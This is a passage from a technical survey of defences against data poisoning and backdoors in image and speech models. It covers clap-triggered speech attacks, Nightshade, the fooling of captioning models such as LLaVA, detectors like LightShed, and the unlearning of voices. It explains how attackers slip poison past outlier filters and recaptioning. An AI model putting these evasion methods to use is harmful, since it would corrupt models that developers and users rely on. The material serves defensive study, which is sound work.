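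The majority filter avoids this problem because it compares each clip with similar clips across all labels. A clip of "bird" with a quiet clap still sounds like "bird", so the filter compares it with other clips of "bird". About nine in ten of these are labelled "unknown word", so the filter rejects the false label "left".

This filter fails when the poisoned clips contain a loud clap. At 50% volume, it removed only 0.02% of the poison, about one clip, and attack success stayed at 99.51%. The clips were probably grouped by the clap instead of the word, which would put the poisoned clips in their own clusters, with "left" as the majority label. With a clap at 2% volume, attack success was 0.49%. The filter also missed about 130 poisoned clips when the sound was a dog's bark, and the attack still succeeded 22% of the time.

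Thebaud and colleagues also tried deleting clips only from the class with the most flagged examples. In the main test, this reduced the loss of clean data to 0.26% but raised attack success to 5.15%. When the poison came from the much smaller "no" class, the filter cleaned the wrong class, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

### Features that never saw the labels

The majority filter differs from the older methods in both its test and its features, so the speech results don't show which of the two made the difference. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) separates them on CIFAR-10. The attacker changes 3% of the labels and none of the images. The test is always the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label from it.

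For dogs labelled as cats, the test had an AUROC of 0.546, barely above chance, when it used features from a classifier trained on the poisoned labels. A classifier that has learned to call certain dogs cats places them among the cats, so their neighbours are also labelled as cats. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a classifier trained on correct labels, so labels damage the features only when they are wrong.

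Label-free features do not fix the older filters, however. Within the "cat" class, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned classifier's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, where it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The method relies on structure that forms in a classifier's features when the classifier learns the backdoor. DINOv2's features lack that structure because DINOv2 never learned the backdoor.

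Dey and Islam also counted how many clean images each filter deletes to catch 90% of the poison. For trucks labelled as deer, activation clustering deletes 8,630, spectral signatures deletes 11,145, and a filter that compares each image with the average DINOv2 features of every class deletes 69. The dogs are harder to catch. The class-average filter deletes 2,082 clean images, activation clustering deletes 23,617, and spectral signatures doesn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class.

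After retraining, the class-average filter reduced attack success from 99.7% to 0.2% for the trucks, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for the dogs. An attacker could also evade the filter easily by choosing flips that would score low on it. The filter found 1.4% of these flips, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%.

### When the labels are right

Clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so a majority vote finds no wrong label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that this kind of poison also defeats plain spectral filters. In *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, and found that how well a filter works depends heavily on the attack. The table below includes SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that the poison distorts less easily, and SAGE, their own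 filter.

| Attack | Attack success, no filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminates one attack and has no real effect on the other three. Poison made up only 10% of the target class in each case, so these failures can't be due to poison outnumbering the clean data, as the failure with the clap might have been.

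Han and colleagues also tested Deep k-NN on clean-label attacks that have no trigger and aim to get one particular test image misclassified. On average, it found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned images. It could detect some of them because these attacks alter an image until its features resemble those of another class, so its neighbours may have a different label from its own, correct one.

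Attack success still fell sharply after retraining, in one case from 75% to 10%, although the filter had caught only 19 poisoned images. The filter may not have caused the drop. Accuracy in the same test also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, even though only about 205 of 50,000 images had been removed, which suggests that something else about the training had changed.

SAGE replaces the class label with a different kind of label. The defender verifies a few images as clean ($g_j = 0$) or poisoned ($g_j = 1$), and each remaining image $i$ gets the score

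$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The filter deletes images that score 0.5 or more. With 20 verified clean images and two verified poisons, it caught at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test without a trigger on CIFAR-10, and deleted between 270 and 510 clean ones.

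Class labels matter only for choosing the clean examples. In further tests, the filter deleted about 200 clean images when the verified images were spread evenly over the ten classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were picked regardless of class. Finding the two poisons is a larger obstacle. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind.

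There is less evidence for speech. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack on speech classifiers as resistant to spectral signatures, but gives no figures for that filter. *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that uses no class labels. The system under attack turns spoken commands into actions. The poisoned recordings were correctly labelled "deactivate" commands, mixed with a car horn and faint noise computed to make them resemble "activate". With 10% of the eligible recordings poisoned, the system obeyed the wrong command in 99.8% of tests.

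The filter is a classifier trained on other recordings to recognise computed noise. It reduced attack success to 1.1% at 10% poison, but only to 23.7% at 20%. It can find poison that is correctly labelled because this attack has to add computed noise, which ordinary speech does not contain. The sleepy "Amazon" recordings that Suri and colleagues used on a speech generator don't contain it either, so this filter would probably miss them.

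## Running outlier filters on captioned images and transcribed speech

A captioned photograph has no class label, so a filter has to look for other signs of poison, such as a caption that doesn't fit the picture or an image-caption pair on which a generator makes unusually large errors. Much of the evidence on how well these filters work comes from the developers of Nightshade, a tool that artists can apply to their pictures before posting them. If a company collects the pictures without permission and trains a generator on them, the generator learns the wrong content for one concept. The developers described Nightshade in 2023 and published the work in 2024. They tested the filters to see whether a company could easily remove the poison, so they had an interest in the filters failing.

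### How Nightshade poisons one concept

In image generators such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers, and the diffusion model learns to produce those numbers rather than pixels. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how Nightshade exploits this step. It makes small changes to a picture of a dog that move the picture's encoded features towards those of a cat. People and standard classifiers still recognise a dog, and the caption "dog" is still correct, so this is clean-label poison. But the generator trains on the encoded features, so it learns to associate "dog" with something closer to a cat.

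A few hundred such pictures can be enough because a dataset may contain few examples of any one concept. Suppose a company trains on 500,000 captioned pictures, of which 800 are about dogs, and 300 of those 800 are poisoned. The poison is 0.06% of the dataset but 37.5% of the pairs about dogs. In the garbage truck experiment, where the dataset had only ten concepts, an attacker had to poison 10% of the images for them to make up 47% of the pairs with the target caption. Martin and colleagues note that many concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a large public collection of captioned pictures, have relatively few images, and that even tens of poisoned examples can noticeably shift what a model learns about them.

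The damage also spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" can degrade generated pictures of wolves and puppies, because the model represents these words in similar ways. A defender who notices poor pictures of wolves may therefore have to look for the cause among the training pictures of dogs.

### What the filters caught

Nightshade tested a filter that discards the captioned images with the highest training loss, measured as the generator's error in predicting noise. Poisoned pairs should have larger errors, because a caption of "dog" should be a poor guide to features that resemble a cat. The filter had a recall of 47%, a precision of 73% and a false positive rate of 10%. Removing everything it flagged lowered the attack success rate by less than five percentage points, because enough poison remained for the attack to work.

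They also tested a filter that scores how well each picture fits its caption. Large web datasets often go through this kind of check anyway, to remove captions that are file names or advertisements. Its results depended heavily on the poison:

| Poison | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Crude mismatches, such as a cat captioned "dog" | 89% | 91% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 63% |

A third filter looked for outliers among gradients. An example's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's weights, and a poisoned example might push the weights in an unusual direction. This filter caught less than 32% of the poisoned pairs, so it would leave more than 204 out of 300 in the dataset.

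A defender could also count how often each concept appears and investigate sudden increases. In the example above, the number of captions that mention a dog jumps from 500 to 800. However, the developers point out that concept frequencies in real datasets change all the time, with news, fashions and the countries that the pages come from. The count may not change if artists apply Nightshade to pictures they would have posted anyway. An unusual count also identifies only the concept, so the defender would still have to work out which of the 800 pairs to delete.

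Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need class labels, so these filters are substitutes for them. The results show how the substitutes perform on a generator's data, but do not directly compare them with those two methods on the same poison.

### 300 poisons among 500,000 pairs

The 73% precision of the high-loss filter sounds usable, but precision depends on how much poison the tested data contains. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the dataset, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

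$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 73% only if about 37% of the tested pairs are poisoned, which is a larger share than most defenders would face.

With 300 poisoned pairs among 500,000, the same filter catches 141 and leaves 159. It also discards 10% of the 499,700 clean pairs, or 49,970. Only 141 of the 50,111 pairs it removes are poisoned, a precision of about 0.3%. To reach 73% precision on this dataset while catching the same 141 poisoned pairs, it could wrongly flag only 52 clean pairs, about one in 10,000.

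The Speech Commands experiment by Thebaud and colleagues was much more favourable to a filter because about 6.3% of the training clips (5,407 of 85,511) were poisoned. The table shows how much of the difference between the two results comes from this share. The second and third rows are hypothetical and apply one filter's error rates to the other dataset's mix of poisoned and clean examples.

| Filter's error rates | Dataset | Poison caught | Poison left | Clean examples discarded | Precision |
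|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 300 in 500,000 | 141 | 159 | 49,970 | 0.3% |
| High loss | 5,407 in 85,511 | 2,541 | 2,866 | 8,010 | 24% |
| Majority filter, two passes | 300 in 500,000 | 299 | 1 | 27,484 | 1.1% |
| Majority filter, two passes | 5,407 in 85,511 | 5,392 | 15 | 4,406 | 55% |

Even the filter that almost completely removed the clap would have a precision of about 1% on the larger dataset. A defender might still accept that, because it would leave only one poisoned pair and keep 94.5% of the clean data. The high-loss filter's low precision is a smaller problem than the 159 poisoned pairs it misses. Low precision matters more if people check the flagged pairs before deleting them. With the high-loss filter, they would have to look through about 355 pairs for each poisoned one, and a Nightshade picture would look right to them.

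### Why Nightshade pictures don't stand out

An outlier filter for a classifier can search within each class, because all the pictures labelled "speed limit" should look alike. Captions don't divide pictures into separate classes. A picture captioned "A dog and a child on a beach at dusk" belongs with pictures of dogs, children, beaches and evening scenes, and it can be unusual for one of these groups but typical of the others.

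A defender could build rough groups from the nouns in the captions. In a "dog" group with 37.5% poison, the condition for spectral signatures would require the averages of the clean and poisoned pictures to lie at least 4σ apart, compared with 7.7σ at 10% poison. But σ measures the spread within each group, and photographs, cartoons, logos and paintings of dogs vary much more than road signs of one type do, so the actual distance might have to be larger even though the multiple of σ is smaller.

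Martin and colleagues found some evidence that Nightshade changes a picture's features less than ordinary differences in content do. They took nine artworks and made three altered versions of each, one with Nightshade, one with Glaze (a related tool that protects an artist's style) and one with both. They then ran all 36 pictures through LightShed, a network trained to detect such changes, and plotted its internal features. The pictures clustered by artwork, and the alterations were visible only as smaller groups within each cluster. In a real dataset, the defender has one version of each picture and can't compare it with the original. A two-dimensional plot of so few pictures can't establish how large the difference is, but it suggests that a filter looking for distant outliers would mostly find unusual subjects.

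Clean web data also contains many pairs with large errors. A caption may name the photographer, quote a joke or describe the page instead of the picture. The Nightshade paper attributes the high-loss filter's 10% false positive rate to this noise and variety. Warden's listening check made mislabelled clips much rarer in the Speech Commands data.

The loss also varies with the diffusion step. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, measured the noise-prediction loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 poisoned ones at 21 evenly spaced steps. For all pictures, the loss was highest at step 0, where the input has no added noise to predict, and fell almost to zero at the last step, where the input is nearly all noise. The poison raised the loss at low to middle steps but made no difference at step 0 or at the high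 steps.

A filter that averages the loss over all steps therefore includes many measurements that can't distinguish the two groups. One that used only the low to middle steps might find more poison, though Styborski and colleagues didn't test a filter. The poison they used was also designed to increase this loss, whereas Nightshade's perturbation imitates another concept, so a high-loss filter should have a better chance against their poison than against Nightshade.

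The filter also discards the clean pairs with the largest errors rather than a random tenth of the data. These probably include rare animals, unfamiliar clothing and unusual styles as well as bad captions. The Nightshade paper argues that a generator needs such examples to handle unusual requests. If a dataset has only 20 pictures of a rare bird and the filter removes 15, the model may no longer be able to draw it, even though the average quality score barely changes. This loss is plausible, but the paper's filter results don't measure it.

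The last reason applies mainly to the filter that compares pictures with captions. Nightshade changes a picture's features as the generator's encoder computes them, but a filter with a different network may still classify the picture as a dog, which matches the caption. This explains why the filter's recall falls from 89% on crude mismatches, which any good image network can recognise, to 47% on Nightshade. The high-loss filter uses a generator's own features, so its weak result is more likely due to noise in the clean data.

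### Counting flags by concept

A weak filter may reveal which concept an attacker has poisoned, even if it can't identify the poisoned pairs. In the example with 800 dog pairs, the high-loss filter flags 141 of the 300 poisoned pairs and about 50 of the 500 clean ones. That is 191 flags, or 24% of the dog pairs, compared with 10% of the rest of the dataset. If all 800 pairs were clean, the filter would flag about 80, with a standard deviation of 8.5, so 191 is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

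In the speech experiment, Thebaud and colleagues similarly found that 66% of the clips their filter removed had the label the attacker had chosen. A defender of captioned images could count the flagged pairs for each common noun in the captions, then replace or closely inspect the pairs for the nouns with the most flags.

This calculation assumes that the filter flags about 10% of clean pairs for every concept. In practice the rate must vary, and the filter might flag 24% of pairs for a noun such as "abstract" or "collage" without any poison. The defender would therefore need a baseline for each concept from older data that is probably clean. The method also fails for very common concepts. With 50,000 clean pictures of dogs, 300 poisoned ones would raise the share of flagged pairs only from 10% to 10.2%. But the poison would then be only 0.6% of the dog pictures, so it might have little effect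 on the model.

### Detectors trained on a known tool

All of these filters look for unusual examples without using any information about how the attacker made the poisoned ones. A defender who has a copy of the attacker's tool can do much better. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used publicly available protection tools to make poisoned pictures and trained a detector on them. The detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones in their test. At those rates, it would remove all 300 poisoned pairs from the dataset of 500,000 and no clean pairs.

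Martin and colleagues explain how it works:

1. A network called an autoencoder takes in a picture, suppresses its content and tries to reconstruct only the perturbation.
2. LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of the reconstruction, a measure of how varied its values are. A blank reconstruction has an entropy of zero.
3. If the entropy exceeds a threshold of about 0.07, LightShed flags the picture as poisoned.

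It can then subtract the reconstruction from the picture, but a defender who only wants to filter the dataset can stop at the flag.

LightShed needs no class labels and doesn't require clean pictures to resemble each other. It looks for traces of the poisoning tool, much as the speech filter looked for computed noise in correctly labelled commands. This is good evidence that a generator's training data can be filtered. The Nightshade paper showed only that general-purpose filters worked badly on its poison, and LightShed can filter that poison as long as the defender can obtain the tool that makes it.

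A detector that flags none of 1,000 clean pictures could still flag many in a large dataset, because its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 500 clean pairs among 500,000. Its precision would then be 37.5%, which is still more than a hundred times that of the high-loss filter.

### Does a trained detector recognise a new tool?

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so one model can recognise poison from several tools. The project page describes detection more narrowly, as identifying "known poisoning techniques" whose characteristics are learned from public examples. Such examples are easy to make for Glaze and Nightshade, since people have downloaded them more than 8.8 million times. If an attacker writes a private tool, the defender has no examples from it to train on.

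Martin and colleagues tested LightShed, without retraining it, on noise patterns they controlled. They made 288 altered versions of one clean picture by combining six types of noise, six masks that set where the noise appeared, and eight noise strengths.

| Noise | Flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 |
| Nightshade | 45 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 37 |
| Glaze | 24 |
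| Gaussian noise enlarged twofold | 20 |
| Gaussian noise enlarged fourfold | 0 |

Martin and colleagues present the Nightshade and Glaze results as detection rates for the tools' own output. But the rates by noise type, by mask and by strength all add up to the same 174 detections out of 288, so all of them must describe the masked and faded copies. Many of these copies were very faint. At the lowest strength, LightShed flagged only 11 of 36 pictures across all noise types, compared with 26 of 36 at the strength where it did best. The 50% rate for Glaze therefore doesn't mean that LightShed misses half of the pictures that artists protect with Glaze.

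The Gaussian results are more useful for judging how the detector would handle something new. LightShed never flagged the coarsest noise, which Martin and colleagues say is because nothing in the training data resembled it. This is a blind spot, although random coarse noise doesn't poison a generator, and nobody has shown that an effective poison could take that form. LightShed did flag most pictures with fine-grained Gaussian noise, which isn't poison either, so it seems to respond to fine noise in general. That may help it detect poison from new tools that leave similar traces, but it could also lead it to flag grainy photographs and scanned prints.

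A user study in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) gives further reason for doubt, though it concerns the related problem of removing perturbations. LightShed failed to remove the perturbation of a third tool, Mist, and participants judged the clean pictures better than LightShed's versions in over 85% of comparisons. LightShed might still have flagged the pictures, because a detector can recognise a perturbation that it can't remove.

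*Customization under Fire* (2026) examines a trained detector for poisoned LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image generator a new style or subject. The detector, PEFTGuard, analyses the numbers in the file instead of the training pictures. After training on 200 clean and 200 poisoned files, it reached up to 84% in detection performance and caught every poisoned file when the test files had the same target as the training files. The test set had 50 clean and 50 poisoned files, so if the 84% is accuracy and comes from the same run as the perfect recall, the detector wrongly flagged 16 of the clean files. It generalised poorly to unseen targets, so an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new one.

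A perturbation detector also misses poison that contains no perturbation. The photographs with false garbage truck captions are ordinary pictures with a patch, so a filter that compares pictures with captions would work better on them. With a recall of 89%, it would leave 33 of 300 mismatched pairs. The pictures of boys with a Nike logo are harder to detect because they have no perturbation and their captions are accurate but incomplete. Both filters would probably pass them, and a defender would need to notice that one word appears with one logo too often.

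### What the filters for speech data measure

Companies that train text-to-speech systems already filter their recordings, mainly to improve quality. They commonly check the words, the speaker's voice and the sound quality.

| Filter | What it compares | Poison it could catch | Poison it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript match | The transcript and the output of speech recognition | A recording with the wrong words | A hostile tone, a stranger's voice |
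| Voice consistency | Speaker vectors from recordings of the same person | A stranger's recording under that person's name | A changed tone in the right voice |
| Audio quality | Estimated noise, or a predicted listener rating | A loud added sound, obvious distortion | A clean recording in the wrong tone |

A transcript filter can be very strict about words. If the Confucius4-TTS developers' 2.5% limit is a share of words, a single disagreement between their speech recognition systems would reject any clip of 40 words or fewer. Because those systems produce the transcripts, an outsider who uploads a recording can't attach a false one. To teach the model the wrong words, an attacker would have to make several speech recognition systems mishear the recording in the same way. The filter is therefore a reasonable defence against false transcripts, the speech equivalent of a cat captioned "dog".

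Systems such as Confucius4-TTS train on pairs of recordings, a reference and a target, that should be of the same speaker. If the target is of somebody else, the model learns to ignore or change the reference voice. A filter can compute a speaker vector for each recording and reject pairs whose vectors are too far apart. But people sound different when they whisper, shout or have a cold. A strict threshold would remove much of this speech, just as a high-loss filter removes unusual pictures, and the system might then have trouble with expressive voices.

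An audio quality filter is designed to find sounds that bother listeners, so it might reject a loud clap and accept a quiet one. A perturbation computed to be inaudible could be even harder to detect.

The sleepy "Amazon" recordings would probably pass all three filters. Their transcripts are correct, and synthetic speech should have little background noise. A filter that detects synthetic speech wouldn't isolate them either, because the neutral recordings in that training set are synthetic too.

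No published study appears to have tested any of these three filters on poisoned text-to-speech data, so the predictions in the table are based on what each filter measures rather than on observed recall or false positive rates. There is little evidence even for systems that recognise speech. Thebaud and colleagues knew of no earlier published defence against poisoning for any speech system when they wrote up their filter. *SpeechGuard* (2026) still describes a gap in backdoor defences for speech recognition and calls for more testing of methods borrowed from images and text.

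A filter for the drowsy tone could start with speaking rate, but judging clips one by one would discard too much clean data. Suppose the rate varies between clips with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and the planted clips are on average 20% slower than normal. A filter that rejects every clip at least that slow would catch half of the poison and discard about 16% of the clean data. Comparing the average rates of clips containing different words would work better. The average rate of 100 ordinary clips has a standard error of only 2%, so if 100 clips with "Amazon" are 20% slower on average, the difference is ten standard errors.

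As with the flags for dogs, the defender would first find the trigger word and then examine the recordings that contain it. The defender would have to allow for some words normally being spoken differently, since people may well say "goodnight" more slowly than "hurry". The defender also has to choose in advance what to measure. Speed, pitch and loudness are easy to compute for millions of clips, but a sarcastic or insincere tone is harder to measure.

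## Correcting labels, retraining and voting

Instead of deleting suspicious examples from a labelled dataset, a defender can correct their labels and retrain, or leave them in, train many classifiers and use their majority vote to limit the poison's effect. Both methods depend on labels that can be replaced or counted, so neither transfers easily to captions, transcripts or generated content. Deleting examples and retraining doesn't require labels, but it fails for a different reason on models that copy voices.

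### Why correcting a label can work better than deleting the example

In the Speech Commands experiment by Thebaud and colleagues, the attacker added a clap to 5,407 clips and labelled them "left". Suppose a defender finds 90% of these clips. Deleting the ones found leaves 541 clips with a clap, all labelled "left". If the defender corrects their labels instead, 4,866 of the clips with a clap are labelled "unknown word" and 541 are still labelled "left".

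Let $q$ be the share of training examples with the trigger that have the attacker's label, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives that label when it detects the trigger. With two possible labels, the average loss on these examples is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. After the deletion, $q$ is still 1. After the correction, it is 0.1, and because a classifier reports only its most probable label, it would report "unknown word". A real classifier also uses the rest of the recording, so neither value would hold exactly. But the comparison suggests why a deletion filter has to catch almost every clip with a clap, while a defender who relabels can afford to miss some.

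A similar effect probably explains why the attack failed at 1% poison on the classifier that Pan and colleagues trained on generated pictures, since most of the patched pictures had the right label. Corrected labels can come from people or from a classifier trained without the suspect examples, as in the slower check for activation clustering.

Relabelling can lead the classifier to associate a clap with "unknown word", because all the clips with a clap came from that class. The classifier might then get a genuine "left" wrong if somebody claps. The defender could avoid this by adding claps to clips of every word. Relabelling does nothing against clean-label poison, which already has the right label.

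### What a new caption changes

A company that trains an image generator can have a captioning model rewrite every caption, so it doesn't need a filter to choose which ones to replace. Most companies already do this to improve quality. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 popular image generators and found documentation on the training data for ten. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used machine-written captions.

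Wu and colleagues expect dirty-label poison to fail when a captioner overwrites the captions in the training data. If an attacker captions a photograph of a dog "A photo of a garbage truck", the captioner should replace that with "dog", so the generator trains on a correct image-caption pair.

Correcting the captions would not remove the patch that Pan and colleagues added to their photographs. In their ten-class set with 10% poison, 47% of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks have the patch, and no other pictures do. With correct captions, no garbage truck pictures would have it, but about 10% of the pictures in each of the other nine classes would. A classifier would ignore a patch that appears with nine different labels, since it no longer predicts any of them. A generator has to reproduce its training pictures, so it might add the patch to a tenth of its outputs for those nine captions,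 or to more if it also amplifies the patch at this lower concentration.

### Nightshade with every caption rewritten

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested recaptioning against their own poison. They replaced all the captions with new ones written by BLIP, a captioning model, and trained two generators on the result. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points in both.

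The attack could survive even if BLIP captioned every picture correctly, because the original captions of Nightshade pictures are already correct. An accurate captioner writes "dog" again and recreates the pair that the attacker planted. Wu and colleagues likewise explain that the hidden change affects the generator's encoder but doesn't transfer to the captioner.

They add that this also limits the attacker, who has to know the generator's feature space to compute the change. Poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on another. A company that keeps its encoder private therefore has some protection, and recaptioning does not change this.

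### When the captioner itself is fooled

Recaptioning makes the defender dependent on the captioner. Wu and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a captioner would describe something else, such as a cat instead of a statue. The captioner then adds the false caption itself, turning the picture into dirty-label poison after it has entered the dataset.

They tried this on three public captioners, with pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many high-resolution photographs. They counted a caption as wrong only if it named the attacker's concept, left out the real one and fitted a picture of the attacker's concept better. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, including 125 successfully miscaptioned pictures for each of 25 concepts. For comparison, they trained it on unaltered pictures with captions changed by hand.

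| Pictures | Captioner | Altered pictures wrongly captioned | Poison success, fooled captioner | Poison success, captions changed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | LLaVA | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | BLIP-3 | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | CogVLM | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
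| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 91% | 95% | 85% |

The poison success rate here is the share of generated pictures that a CLIP classifier did not assign to the requested concept. A clean model fails this test about 9% of the time. Poison made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, a large share, but 25 pictures per concept were enough for a success rate above 60%. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller generator from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, the rate was 97%.

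Many companies use the same few public captioners, so an attacker who can fool one of them can reach several generators. A defender could caption each picture with two unrelated models and discard it if the captions conflict, as the Confucius4-TTS developers do with speech recognition systems. But the attacker may be able to fool both models. Wu and colleagues also attacked captioning services from Google and Microsoft without access to the models, and report success rates above 73%.

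### Would fuller captions break the link?

Longer captions don't help once an attacker has fooled the captioner, because it describes the wrong scene at greater length. Wu and colleagues gave CogVLM five instructions, from using as few words as possible to writing the most detailed caption. They measured how well each caption of an altered picture fitted the attacker's target picture, relative to an accurate caption of that target. The fit averaged between 94% and 98% for every instruction, and 95% for the most detailed one.

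Fuller captions could do more against the Nike logo that Suri and colleagues tied to the word "boy", because nothing in those pictures fools a captioner. If the new captions say "a boy in a T-shirt with a Nike logo", the model can link the logo to the words "Nike logo" and learn from clean pictures of boys that "boy" alone doesn't imply a logo.

For recaptioning to work, the captioner would have to mention the logo nearly every time. Suppose a dataset has 300 planted pictures of boys and 300 clean ones, and the captioner names the logo in 90% of the planted pictures. That leaves 330 pictures whose captions mention a boy but no logo, and 30 of them (9%) still show the logo. A classifier trained on data with 9% wrong labels would usually predict the majority label. A generator samples from what it has learned, so the logo could still appear in about 9% of its pictures of boys, or more with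 amplification. A rate of 9% is far below the 96.9% that Suri and colleagues measured, but about ten times the rate before the attack.

Real captioners may do worse than 90% on a small logo. The default instruction in the most popular public captioning tool, which Wu and colleagues also used, is to write twenty words or fewer, and captions of ordinary pictures averaged about 120 characters. I know of no experiment that measures how often captioners mention planted logos or styles, or whether mentioning them weakens the attack. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on the "boy" pictures.

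### Re-transcribing speech

The equivalent remedy for text-to-speech is to run speech recognition on every recording and replace its transcript with the result. This corrects the error when somebody has transcribed "stop" as "go". It does not change the drowsy recordings that mention Amazon, because their transcripts were already correct. The model still trains on those sentences spoken in a sleepy voice.

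A transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so a new transcript can't fix the error when a stranger's recording is labelled with another person's name. The defender would have to correct the name instead, by computing a speaker vector for each clip and regrouping the clips by voice. A voice-cloning system could then pair the stranger's recording with others by the same speaker, which makes it a valid training example. This method is similar to the voice consistency filter, but it keeps the recording instead of discarding it.

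If the poison plants a tone, the defender could add a description of it, such as "slow and sleepy", to the condition. The word "Amazon" would then no longer be the only part of the condition that predicts the tone. Some speech generators accept such descriptions, and Suri and colleagues used one of these generators to make their poison. But a model such as Confucius4-TTS, which receives only text and a reference voice, has no input for the description. I know of no published test of this remedy, and it would require a program that can recognise the planted tone.

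### Deleting recordings doesn't remove a voice

If a defender can find the drowsy recordings, deleting them and retraining should remove the planted tone, because the model did not have it before the attack. This fails when the unwanted behaviour is copying a particular person's voice.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained VoiceBox, a voice-cloning model, on 50,000 hours of English speech. They then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers, who each had about 20 minutes of recordings and together made up less than 0.01% of the data. They gave the retrained model a clip of a deleted speaker as the reference and used a speaker recognition network to measure how similar the output was to that voice.

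| Treatment | Similarity, ten speakers | Similarity, others | Word errors, ten speakers | Word errors, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retrain from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Continue training without the ten | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Train backwards on the ten | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Push outputs for the ten away from the original model's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
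| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Retraining barely reduced the similarity. The speakers listed as "others" in the table were not in the training data, and VoiceBox copied their voices almost as well. It had learned from thousands of hours of speech how to imitate any voice it receives, so a user can supply the missing voice with a few seconds of audio. A classifier has no input at test time that would let a user put the deleted examples back.

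Training backwards on the ten speakers' recordings damaged the model for all speakers. Pushing its outputs away from the original ones gave low similarity, but almost half of the words were wrong. Kim and colleagues think the model had learned to produce noise.

Teacher-guided unlearning gives the model a better target. The original VoiceBox reads a sentence without a reference clip, which produces a random voice. The new model receives the same sentence with a clip of a speaker to be forgotten, and learns to produce the random voice instead. For all other speakers it trains as usual. The resulting similarity of 0.169 is about what the network measures between recordings of two different people. The method also worked on a speaker who had never been in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It therefore teaches the model a new response to a voice, largely regardless of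 whether that voice was in the training data.

### Erasing 1, 15 and 100 speakers from StyleTTS 2

In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on StyleTTS 2 with larger numbers of speakers. They use "poisoning" to mean the erasure of voices by the model's owner, who knows whose voices to erase and has recordings of them. The experiment therefore does not test recovery from an attack.

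They froze most of the model and trained only the diffusion module that produces the numerical description of a voice and its style:

1. Pick a recording of a speaker the model should keep. Its voice is the target.
2. Half of the time, replace the reference with a recording of a speaker to erase.
3. Train the module to produce the target voice in either case.

The version that worked best takes its target from the model's own style encoder, applied to the real recording. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tested adding a penalty for outputs that resemble the erased speakers. The table gives results for speakers who were in the training data. The AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well similarity to the reference separates kept speakers from erased ones. Quality is a program's prediction of listener ratings from 1 to 5.

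| Speakers erased | Penalty | Similarity, erased | Similarity, kept | AUC | Word errors, erased | Quality, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 0.5 | 2.7–2.8% | 4.3 |
| 1 | No | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 7.9% | 3.4 |
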